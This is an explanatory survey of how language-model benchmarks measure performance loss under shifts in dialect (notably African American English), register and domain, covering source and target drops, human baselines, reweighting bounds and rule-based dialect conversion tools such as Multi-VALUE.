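# Measuring how well language models cope with dialect and register: benchmarks, test designs and their errors

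## Dialect, register and domain as shifts in data

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Dunlap and McCoy (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* that most evaluations of language understanding use a standardized dialect. For English, that usually means standard American English, the edited variety found in American newspapers and textbooks. Many people who use the models write and speak differently, and a growing body of research tries to measure how much worse a model does when only the language variety changes.

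Keeping everything else the same is the hard part. Here is one request in three forms:

- Standard American English: "My sister is applying for a job, and she usually gets nervous in interviews. Is there a list of questions she can practice with?"
- African American English (AAE), the dialect that many Black Americans speak: "My sister applying for a job, and she be getting nervous in interviews. Is it a list of questions she can practice with?"
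- Standard American English in the style of a text message: "hey so my sister's applying for a job & she usually gets nervous in interviews.. any list of questions she can practice with?"

A fair test would hold constant what the writer wants to know, how much the writer tells the model, and what counts as a good answer. The AAE version above also keeps the capitals and punctuation of the first version. If it had dropped those and added "lol", a worse reply could have come from the dialect, the informality or the typing, and no score could show which. The text message may also change what counts as a good answer, because a casual question can call for a shorter, more casual reply.

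### Varieties of speakers and varieties of situations

Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in their textbook chapter *Dialects and Style*, tie dialects to particular groups of speakers and registers to particular situations of use. A dialect has its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and Standard American English is a dialect in this sense too. According to *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement*, mainstream dialects differ from others in the support they get from institutions such as schools.

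Register varies with purpose, audience and medium. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compare five registers in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, amateur fiction and news. They count 67 grammatical and lexical features in each, because registers of the same language differ mostly in how often features occur, and less in which features exist.

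Dialect and register overlap in practice. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) quotes the linguist Richard Hudson's remark that "one man's dialect is another man's register". Wolfram and Schilling note that AAE speakers who shift to a more formal tone may feel that they are changing register and dialect at once. They also describe William Labov's interviews in New York City in the 1960s, where speakers of every social class used stigmatized pronunciations (such as "fahm" for "farm") less often as they moved from relaxed talk to reading word lists aloud. *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students* (Fitton, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison in which eighth graders used AAE forms at a higher rate in speech than in writing, while third graders showed no significant difference.

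Collecting dialect text is difficult partly because speakers may drift toward standard forms when they talk to a stranger. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) started with a public archive of more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers and kept only the 48 in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. Even in this selection, 37 of 100 five-turn excerpts contained none of the five AAE features that the researchers looked for. Dialect features occur at varying rates, so a short passage by a fluent speaker may contain none of them.

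The overlap is easier to count in Arabic, whose speakers use a standard variety for formal purposes and regional dialects for everyday ones, a situation known as diglossia. Al Hussen and Shormani (2026), in *Digital diglossia*, sorted 10,000 public posts by topic and variety. On X, 25% of the posts about politics were colloquial, compared with 86% of the posts in a category they call "fun". The share also differed by platform within a topic, since 37% of posts about culture were colloquial on X and 68% on Facebook. A researcher who compared a model's scores on the colloquial and standard posts would therefore, to a fair degree, be comparing entertainment with politics.

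In *ALDi*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2023) conclude that dialect and formality are "related yet not interchangeable". They analysed annotators' labels for text from three Arabic newspapers. The annotators marked sentences from the articles as standard 94% of the time, compared with 57% for readers' comments. This difference suggests an effect of register, but the paper also discusses presidents who mix levels of dialect within formal speeches, perhaps using the standard to sound authoritative and dialect to seek sympathy.

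*Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) reports that register accounts for more of the variation in grammatical and lexical frequencies than dialect does. This finding is about text, not model accuracy, but it is a reason to worry about dialect tests that don't control for register.

### Dialect and error

Three features of African American English (AAE) recur in tests of language models, and the request about the sister uses all of them. The zero copula omits a form of "to be", as in "She a teacher", an example from the linguist Lisa Green's *African American English/Predicative noun phrases*. Habitual *be* marks something that happens regularly, so "he be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school, whether or not he is walking now. Existential *it* replaces standard "there", so "It's a fly on my back", an example from APiCS Online's *Survey chapter*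 on AAE, means "There's a fly on my back".

Differences in dialect, register and domain are not mistakes. Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* explains when speakers of African American English can drop the copula. They can drop it in the present tense but not the past, and never when it is first person singular, stressed or at the end of a phrase. "She always studying" therefore follows the rule, while "I always studying" breaks it because the subject is first person singular. "She alwasy studying" contains a typing error that belongs to no dialect.

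People can also get AAE wrong, which would make no sense if it were just careless standard English. In Pullum's example, from a 1996 newspaper column, an invented cab driver says "What you be talkin' 'bout" about the conversation he is having. Habitual *be* cannot refer to a conversation in progress, so an AAE speaker would say "What you talkin' 'bout".

A sentence can contain both dialect features and errors. In Fitton and colleagues' example, "She walk to store earlier", the bare "walk" for a past event follows AAE grammar, while the missing "the" fits neither AAE nor standard English. They coded the two kinds of departure separately in stories by 207 African American students, which let them test the effect of AAE forms in a way that a single count of all departures would not have allowed. Once they accounted for family income, story length and the departures that fit neither variety,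 the density of AAE forms did not significantly predict reading scores.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that spell-checkers and automatic correction tend to push writing toward the more prestigious variety. When test builders prepare text, a cleaning step meant to fix typos can therefore remove the dialect too. Test builders can also make the opposite error by scattering misspellings through a sentence and labeling the result African American English (AAE).

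### Domains and three kinds of shift

Researchers who build language software often use the word "domain" rather than "dialect" or "register", and they use it loosely. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) notes that it may refer to a topic, to speech versus writing, or to formal prose versus text messages. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term overloaded and lists other factors behind it, including demographics, purpose and medium; *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) adds the author's personality. A corpus labelled "telephone" or "Twitter" therefore differs from a news corpus in topic, register and authorship at once. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) reports that register differences between training and test data often affect parsing and information extraction.

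*Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) proposes replacing the term "domain" with "variety" and treating each corpus as a sample from a space with many dimensions. Dialect and register are then two of those dimensions.

The mathematical definition is cleaner. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the correct output. The joint distribution gives the probability of meeting each pair of input and output. A distribution shift occurs when the training domain S and the new domain T have different joint distributions, P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y). Since

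P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y),

the difference can enter in more than one place.

In an input shift, or covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative was trained only on reviews with wording like "The servers are usually friendly." A review that says "The servers be friendly" is worded differently from the training data, but it is also positive. Most dialect tests aim to isolate this kind of shift.

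Label frequencies, P(Y), can change too. In Al Hussen and Shormani's counts for X, politics makes up about 40% of the standard posts but 20% of the colloquial ones, and "fun" goes from 2% to 19%. A topic classifier that learned from the standard posts how rare entertainment is would choose that label too seldom on the colloquial ones. (This is not a pure case, because the wording of posts within each topic changes as well.)

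Third, P(Y|X) can change, so that the same words call for a different answer. In AAE, "She BEEN married", with stress on the verb, means that she is married and has been for a long time. A reader who knows only standard English will probably take it as "She has been married", which leaves open whether she still is. The correct answer to "Is she married now?" therefore depends on the speaker's dialect. Writers do not always mark the stress, so the written sentence may be identical in the two dialects. More training on standard text does not help and could make the problem worse by strengthening the wrong reading.

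### Why evaluators speak of rare text

Text is "out of distribution" when it comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. When a program learned from a few thousand labelled news sentences, anyone could check this by reading them. Modern language models first learn to predict text from a large part of the web (pretraining), then train further on a smaller collection, such as requests with good replies (fine-tuning). Users then steer the finished model, without changing it, by writing instructions and perhaps a few worked examples into the input (prompting). Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their pretraining data, so an outside evaluator usually cannot show that it lacked a given kind of text.

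African American English (AAE) is scarce but present in open pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic classifier over 12 pretraining corpora. It classified 0.007% of documents in RedPajama as AAE, compared with 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2, and 0.07% (280,604 documents) in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Filtering partly explains the scarcity. A version of C4 made without the usual blocked-word filter has 447,032 AAE documents, so the filter removes about 37% of them, compared with roughly 8% of all documents.

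These counts are unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample of C4 found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The classifier can also miss AAE in documents that are mostly standard English. Some of the genuine AAE is song lyrics, which differ greatly in register from a request for help with a job interview. Evaluators can therefore often support a claim that a dialect or register is rare in the training data, but seldom a claim that it is absent.

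When the training data are closed, perplexity offers indirect evidence. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words):

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives each actual next token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Higher perplexity on African American English (AAE) than on a matched standard text suggests that the model learned from less AAE text. Unusual names and odd spelling also raise perplexity, and higher perplexity does not show that the model will answer wrongly.

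Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, object that earlier robustness tests assumed a shift without measuring it. They also point out that nobody knows the true distribution of text, so they hold the pretrained model fixed and define the shift only against the fine-tuning data, which they control. They fine-tuned models on real prompts from one group of chatbot users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 88% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on the test group's own prompts. The groups differed in when they joined and how much they wrote, so the figure does not estimate a dialect effect, but the same design would work for dialects.

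### Robustness, fairness and capability

Calderon and colleagues use "robustness" for how well a model maintains its score on text from other domains. They measure the loss in two ways. Source drop compares the model's score on the new domain with its score on the training domain, and target drop compares it with the score of a model trained on the new domain. Robustness alone is of little use, because a robust model can still score poorly. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly in standard English and 80% in AAE, while another answers 60% correctly in each. The second is perfectly robust, but the first would serve an AAE speaker better.

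Fairness between speakers means that a system serves one group of people as well as another. Dialect cannot stand in for group membership, because many African Americans do not speak AAE, as Pullum stresses, and those who do can often switch to standard English. If AAE speakers got good answers only after rewording their questions in standard English, scores on the logged questions would be equal even though one group had done extra work. De Timmerman and colleagues distinguish harms that deny people access to services or opportunities from harms of portrayal, as when a system treats AAE as deviant. An accuracy score can miss harms of portrayal entirely.

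Capability is whether the model has the skill being tested, such as working out what habitual *be* means. A model may score low despite understanding the sentence because it got the answer format wrong, or score high without the skill because of an annotation artefact, a pattern in the dataset that gives the label away. The skill also needs to be defined precisely enough to separate detecting a dialect from producing it. De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, detected the five AAE features best of the systems they tried, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.91 out of 1. The same configuration produced the least AAE when they had the models continue the same conversations.

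## Choosing what a drop in score is measured against

Suppose a program that sorts text into positive and negative gets 90% of product reviews right but only 75% of forum posts. The change of register may not explain the 15-point drop, because the forum posts in the test aren't matched to reviews with the same content. The posts may contain more sarcasm, or the people who labelled them may have agreed with each other less often. If a program trained only on forum posts would also get 75%, the move between registers explains none of the drop.

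Rewriting one test into several registers avoids this problem but creates others. Tests that compare different bodies of text are easier to make, but their main difficulty is deciding which score to subtract from which.

### Ten genres and two nearly equal scores

MultiNLI is an early test of this kind. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took sentences from ten sources, including telephone calls, face-to-face conversations, government documents, fundraising letters, travel guides and fiction. The task is natural language inference, in which a model classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. All ten genres are meant to be standard American English, so the test varies register but not dialect. Five genres appear in the training data and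 all ten in the test, so researchers can compare a model's scores on "matched" genres, which were in its training data, with its scores on "mismatched" ones, which were not.

The best of the three models in the paper scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. This small gap is weak evidence of robustness to register, because some genres were harder than others, and that affected accuracy far more than whether the model had trained on them. Within the matched genres, accuracy ranged from 67.9% on articles from the magazine *Slate* to 74.8% on government text, although the model had trained on about 77,000 examples of each. It scored 74.7% on fundraising letters, a genre it had not trained on. A simpler model trained only on telephone calls scored nearly a percentage point higher on face-to-face conversations than on telephone calls.

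MultiNLI is also a weak test of register, because only the first sentence of each pair comes from the source text. Crowdworkers wrote the second, and they mostly wrote tidy sentences. In the telephone genre, an automatic parser analysed 97% of the crowdworkers' sentences as complete, compared with 71% of those from the calls. (Patterns in the crowdworkers' sentences also let a model guess some labels without the skill.)

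### Two reference scores

Calderon and colleagues separate the difficulty of the text from the cost of moving to it. Their method needs three scores:

- SS, for a model that trains and is tested on the source domain
- ST, for the same model on the target domain
- TT, for a model that trains and is tested on the target domain

The source drop (SD) and target drop (TD) are then

SD = SS − ST

TD = TT − ST

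and therefore

SD = TD + (SS − TT).

The term in brackets is the difference between the two home scores, and it is positive when the target domain is harder. It does not contain ST, so it does not depend on how well the model copes with the move.

In their worked example, a model that learned from domain A scores 90 at home and 75 on both B and C. Models that learned from B and C score 80 and 70 at home. The source drop is 15 both times. But the model from A is 5 points worse on B than B's own model, and 5 points *better* on C than C's own model. The example covers all six possible moves:

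| Trained on | Tested on | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A | C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| B | A | 80 | 95 | 90 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |
| B | C | 80 | 65 | 70 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| C | A | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C | B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | 5 | Unobserved |

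The signs of the two drops define four scenarios. In the "classic" case both are positive, and the model does have trouble with the move to the new text. In the "observed" case the score falls, but only because the new text is harder. The "unobserved" case is the easiest to miss in practice, because the score rises on easier text even though a model with the right training would have scored higher still. In the "no challenge" case there is no loss against either reference.

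A model trained on another domain can beat one trained on the target domain because of noise, or because the target domain is too hard to learn from. Calderon and colleagues imagine a set of graduate-level mathematics problems that includes some warm-up exercises. A model trained on school problems can do the warm-ups, while a model trained only on the graduate set may not have learned even the basics.

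The mean source drop and the mean target drop across the six moves are both 2.5. They must be equal because each domain serves equally often as source and as target, so both means include the same home scores. The two means can differ when researchers test only some of the moves. The three moves to a harder domain have a mean source drop of 15 and a mean target drop of 1.7. A paper that tested only those three and reported only the source drop would make the model look six times as fragile as it is over all six moves.

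### How often the text is just harder

To test how much this matters with real data, Calderon and colleagues collected seven tasks with five or six domains each. Four tasks involve classifying text or finding answers in it, and three involve writing questions, summaries or titles. Every domain had enough labelled text to serve as source or target. They ran 21 models through more than 14,000 domain shifts. Some models were fine-tuned on the source domain. The others, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received only a few worked examples from it in the prompt.

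Large source drops mostly occurred on harder target domains. The difference between home scores accounted for at least 75% of the variation in source drop in five of the seven tasks for the fine-tuned models, and at least 71% in all seven for the prompted models. Part of this is arithmetic, because that difference is one of the two terms in the source drop. The high percentages mean that the target drop varied little from one shift to the next, but Calderon and colleagues warn that it was not necessarily small.

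The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the task of judging opinions about particular features of a product, such as a laptop's battery. GPT-4's worst source drop was 28.9 points, but its worst target drop was 6.9. For the best fine-tuned model, the worst drops were 35.3 and 32.4. The two models' source drops are similar, but the target drops show that they have different causes. Most of GPT-4's loss came from harder text, while the fine-tuned model was failing at something that a model with the right training could do.

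One of the seven tasks used the five training genres of MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model, averaged 89.3 on the genre it was trained on and 87.8 on other genres, with a worst source drop of 4.8 and a worst target drop of 2.9. Changing genre, for example from fiction to telephone calls, therefore lowered its score only slightly, but crowdworkers had written half of every item, which limits what this result shows about genre.

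These figures are out of date, since most of the fine-tuned models are from 2019 to 2021 and the strongest prompted model was the original GPT-4. But the warning about source drops does not depend on which models were tested, and it applies to some well-known benchmarks.

BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers five tasks and pairs one large source dataset with three target datasets for each, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For sentiment analysis, the source is Amazon reviews and one of the targets is DynaSent, whose makers looked for examples that models with standard training would misclassify. The targets for detecting toxic comments include an adversarial version of an existing dataset. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses both tasks, describes its out-of-distribution data as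 challenging splits on which the source model performs poorly. If researchers choose target text because models do badly on it, a large drop from the source score is close to guaranteed. Such a test can still rank models or expose particular weaknesses, but it cannot estimate how much a change of register lowers a model's score.

SS is also hard to apply to today's general-purpose chatbots, because it assumes that a model has a home domain, and outsiders can't identify one for a chatbot. A chatbot's score on edited standard text can stand in for SS, but only as a convention. TT is well defined, but it requires enough labelled target text to train a second model, and nobody has that for most dialects and many registers.

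### People as the reference

When TT is unavailable, one substitute is people's score on the new text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used it in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, which studied SQuAD, a test in which each answer is a stretch of words in a Wikipedia paragraph. They repeated SQuAD's original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions had nearly the same instructions and interface each time, and the passages were of similar length, which rules out much of what usually differs between datasets besides the text. The researchers then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new datasets.

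The results are in F1 points, which here measure how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer:

| New test text | Average loss, models | Average loss, people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row is a control because its text comes from the same source as the original test. Any loss there must come from redoing the procedure or from chance. People lost 2.7 points on it, so almost none of their 3.0-point loss on Amazon reviews comes from the text being reviews. The models lost about 16 points more on Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia questions, and the reviews being harder for people cannot explain that gap.

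Miller and colleagues looked for other explanations. On Reddit, 20.3% of sampled questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8.3% in the original test. If such questions are harder for models, this difference might explain the drop. They calculated each model's score by type of question and reweighted the scores to match the mix in the new test. The reweighted scores predicted almost none of the drop. Reweighting by type of answer or by differences in sentence structure explained only a small fraction of it.

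Unlike TT, a human score shows only that the questions have findable answers, not that a model would find them after training on Amazon reviews. It also depends on who answers the questions. Here it was the researchers, graduate students and postdocs who first did 500 practice questions and checked their answers. Crowdworkers without feedback had done significantly worse on the original test. The choice of people would matter even more for a dialect test. Readers who do not know African American English may well misread some AAE text, and if they set the human score, a model that misreads the same sentences would look robust.

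The leaderboard models were trained on Wikipedia questions and are now at least six years old, so their losses are weak evidence about current systems. Models that did better on SQuAD also did better on every new test, and the relationship was almost linear. On Amazon reviews the slope was 1.36, so a model that was one point better on SQuAD was typically 1.36 points better on the reviews. The weakest models therefore lost the most. One that scored 77.2 on SQuAD lost 21 points, while one that scored 94.9 lost 9.2. BOSS apparently shows something similar, since *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports a positive correlation between scores on BOSS's source and target data.

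This seems to clash with another result from Calderon and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model's home score correlates only weakly with its score elsewhere (between −0.28 and 0.31). But Miller and colleagues compared many models on the same new text, while Calderon and colleagues compared many pairs of domains for the same model. Scores on standard text predict reasonably well which model will do best on forum posts, but they poorly predict how well it will do there, because that depends mostly on how hard the posts are.

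### A model that learned from the new text

Seegmiller and Preum also used a target-trained model as the reference, but without labelled answers. They compared groups of chatbot users as part of a larger study from April 2026, called LENS. They divided English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, by type of user, time and region, and formed 192 pairs of training and test data. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each pair, one of these models answered 100 requests, as did an "oracle" model trained on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o judged which answer to each request was better.

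They also used MAUVE to measure how far apart the two sets of prompts were. MAUVE represents each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, sorts the points into clusters, and compares how two samples, P and Q, spread over the clusters. To compare them, it forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1, calculates how far P and Q diverge from each mixture, and summarizes the results as the area under a curve. A score near 1 means the samples are hard to tell apart, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

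| Prompts differ by | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | not given | not given | not given |

(The rates for wins, losses and ties do not quite add up to 100%, and the paper also gives the figure for types of user as 88%.)

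The average loss rate is 73%, which the paper's abstract calls a large performance drop. The figure means that a judge preferred the oracle's answer 73% of the time, not that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of the answers were bad. If the oracle were very slightly better on every request, the loss rate would be 100%. The loss rate is also hard to interpret without the win rate. With 16% ties, two equally good models would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% over time is close to even.

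The results for users and regions are very uneven, and differences in the quality of the training sets can't explain this. Every group and region served as both source and target, so a better training set would have won on other groups' or regions' prompts about as often as a worse one lost. Matching the training prompts to the test prompts must have helped, but it is unclear why. Frequent users often sent variations of one template, and an oracle trained on that template would have an advantage unrelated to dialect or register. Some of the regional difference is between languages, since one of the Paris prompts printed in the paper is in French. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that English dialects may also contribute, but they did not test this.

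MAUVE does not predict the losses well either. Of the three comparisons, the one between types of user had the most similar prompts, yet its loss rate was almost twice as high as that of the comparison over time. One likely reason is that the two models in a comparison over time shared some of their training data. The oracle for month 7 trained on prompts from months 0 to 7, while the model compared with it might have trained on months 0 to 3. For users and regions, the training sets came from separate groups.

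The study has no control for its judge, GPT-4o. The random samples in the last row give a baseline for MAUVE when there is no shift. Comparing two models trained on such samples could have given a similar baseline for the loss rate, and would have revealed whether GPT-4o tends to favour, for instance, whichever answer comes first.

### When varied training data help

If models do poorly on a register because they did not train on it, a more varied training set should help. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested this on authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They used forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan fiction website. Many of the writers contributed to two or all three genres, which removes one of the usual differences between corpora.

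Kiefer and colleagues' strongest system, a fine-tuned version of the open model Gemma 4, reached an F1 score of 0.89 on pairs of reviews when trained on reviews. When trained on stories or forum posts instead, it scored about 0.2 lower, which is a large target drop. For forum posts the target drop was negative, because models trained on reviews or stories did better on them than the model trained on forum posts. How good a reference TT is therefore depends on the target training data. If Kiefer and colleagues had looked only at forum posts, they might have concluded that genre makes no difference.

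Mixed training removed much of the loss. A model trained on all the genres scored best on forum posts (0.78) and on all three tests that pair texts from different genres, where it beat even the models trained on exactly those pairings. It reached 0.77 on pairs of a review and a forum post. But the training mixture contained every genre in the test, so the result does not show that variety prepares a model for a genre missing from its training data. And when Kiefer and colleagues set all texts to 500 words and all datasets to 3,640 pairs, every system did worse across genres, and Gemma lost its clear lead. They attribute this mainly to the smaller training sets. Reviews were still the easiest genre, at 0.86 compared with 0.74 for each of the others, so differences in length and amount of data do not explain why some genres are harder.

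Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, got a less encouraging result when the training mixture did not include the target. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell AI-written from human text on each of four collections, then tested each detector on all four. Training on several collections together improved results on the one left out, but the detectors still did far worse there than on the collections they were trained on.

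Their grid of results gives SS, ST and TT for every pair, and it includes a real "unobserved" case. A detector trained on MIRAGE, a collection with five kinds of text, caught 78.4% of the AI-written text in MIRAGE while wrongly flagging 1% of the human text. It caught 89.1% on academic peer reviews, so its source drop was about −11 points and it seemed to improve. But a smaller detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% on them, so the target drop was about 11 points.

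The grid also shows that the size of a drop depends on how one scores the detector. One of the scores Shen and colleagues report is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one. On FAID, a collection of academic writing, the MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.997 for FAID's own detector. The gap was much larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the MIRAGE detector caught 4.2% of the AI-written texts and FAID's own detector caught 92.4%. In new domains, detectors often labelled human text as AI-written with great confidence. A few such texts hardly affect AUROC, but they make a detector almost useless if false alarms have to be rare.

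### Estimating the drop without new labels

Sometimes researchers have text in the new register but no labels for it at all. They can then estimate the score by reweighting the labelled text they do have. Suppose that 90% of a set of labelled reviews are formal and 10% informal, and that a model gets 10% of the formal and 30% of the informal ones wrong. Its error rate on the reviews is 12%. If half of the forum posts are informal, its expected error rate there is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. In general, with P for the labelled corpus, Q for the new one and ℓ for the model's loss (here, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise),

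E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w(X) · ℓ], where w(X) = Pr_Q(X) / Pr_P(X).

The weight w is how many times as common a kind of text is in the new corpus as in the old one. In the example, it is 5 for informal text and about 0.56 for formal text.

This works only if formality is the one relevant difference. If informal forum posts are also more sarcastic than informal reviews, the true error rate will be above 20%. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that such variables can go missing in two ways. Some are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, but the numerical representation that a model works with does not capture them. Since nobody can correct for a variable without observing it, Lin and colleagues calculate how bad the result could be:

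worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Two of the five factors can be estimated from the data. σ is larger when the observed variables predict the model's errors poorly, and ν is larger when the weights are very uneven. Researchers have to assume values for the other three, which describe the missing variables: how much of the unexplained error these variables account for (C_Y), how much they would change the weights (C_D), and how closely those two effects are correlated (ρ). In the example, σ is about 0.32 and ν about 1.67. The worst-case error rate is then about 25% if the product of the three assumed factors is 0.1, and about 36% if it is 0.3.

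To test whether hidden differences matter in practice, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its results on altered versions of those problems. The usual adjustment was too optimistic, and the error was larger when the alterations changed the reasoning a problem required than when they changed surface details such as the numbers. The new bound reached the true score once they assumed that the missing variables had a strong enough effect. But the bound rises with the assumed strength, so it can be made to fit once the true score is known. The result therefore does not show that anyone would have chosen the right strength beforehand.

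They suggest finding plausible values by hiding some of the observed variables and measuring the effect. The values may differ widely between corpora. When they trained models to minimize the worst-case loss, the best value of the product was about 0.06 for moving from Reddit to the social network Gab, and about 0.8 for moving between sentences that their writers intended to be positive and negative. These are the best settings for training, not direct measurements of what is missing. Still, in the forum example, 0.06 would add 3 points to the estimated error rate and 0.8 would add 43, so a careless choice could make the bound meaningless.

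The method also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of text and hidden variable in the new corpus must have some chance of occurring in the labelled one. This seriously limits its use for dialects. If no AAE speaker wrote any of the labelled text, "She been married" may occur there only as a slip for "She has been married", and reweighting those examples cannot produce the reading in which she is still married.

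## Converting a test into a dialect by machine

In a parallel test, each item exists in two varieties with the same meaning and the same correct answer. Comparing a model's results on the two versions largely avoids the question of whether one text is harder for reasons other than dialect. Someone has to write the second version, changing only the dialect. Speakers of the dialect can do this, but it takes time and money, so many researchers use software.

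### From a grammar atlas to a rule

Two related projects produced the best-known converters. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced rules for 11 features of African American English (AAE) and applied them to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes MultiNLI. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 50 dialects of English.

Multi-VALUE takes its features from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which more than 80 linguists documented 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties. For each variety, eWAVE rates how common each feature is. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of the features and converts a sentence in three steps:

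1. An automatic parser labels each word's part of speech and links it to the word it depends on.
2. The program uses the parse to find places where a feature of the target dialect could occur. Existential *it*, for example, needs a "there" that refers to no place.
3. The program applies each rule with a probability set by the eWAVE rating: 100% for a pervasive or obligatory feature, 60% for one that is neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for a rare one, and 0% for one that is absent or has no rating.

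Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, give the example "She is always studying". The parser labels "is" as a present-tense form of "to be" that depends on "studying". The zero copula rule then deletes "is", giving "She always studying". If the rule for habitual *be* applies too, the result is "She always be studying". Both versions keep the meaning, but only because of "always". Habitual *be* would change the meaning of "She is studying", which can describe a single occasion.

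Much of the work therefore goes into specifying when each rule applies. In VALUE, the copula rule applies only to "is" and "are", and only where the verb is not negated and standard English would allow a contraction. These conditions are close to the restrictions Pullum describes. The rule for double negatives turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but does not change definite objects such as "the camera".

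Other rules rearrange the sentence. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive with "give", so the program keeps the subject of a passive sentence, then adds "give", the person who acts and the bare verb. "The boy was scolded by his teacher" becomes "The boy give his teacher scold".

VALUE also replaces words. Ziems and colleagues compiled 1,988 pairs of standard and AAE words or spellings from a collection of tweets, and the program picks at random among the AAE options for each word. Some of these swaps can change the right answer in an inference test. For example, the options for "probably" include "def", which is usually short for "definitely". Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary because Ziems and colleagues found no systematic vocabulary rules that would work across dialects.

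### How speakers judged the output

For VALUE, three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 pairs of original and converted sentences. A majority of them accepted at least 91% of the changes for every feature they checked. All three accepted between 58% of the changes (for existential *it* and its variant *dey*) and 85% (for possessives without the *'s*). They disagreed less about grammar than about what people would say in a given setting. Conversion errors often came from applying a rule too widely, such as removing the *'s* from the brand name Reese's Pieces.

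For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects checked about 19,000 pairs, enough to assess 92 of the 189 rules. By majority vote, the speakers accepted at least 81% of the changes made by each of these rules, and every change made by 55 of them.

Speakers accepted whole converted questions less often than single changes. Ziems and colleagues converted 7,983 questions from CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. The rules changed 21.6% of the questions for Chicano English and 85.4% for Indian English. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the Chicano English conversions but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher density of dialect features in Indian English. If each change independently has a 90% chance of being right, for example, a question with four changes has only about a 66% chance of being entirely right.

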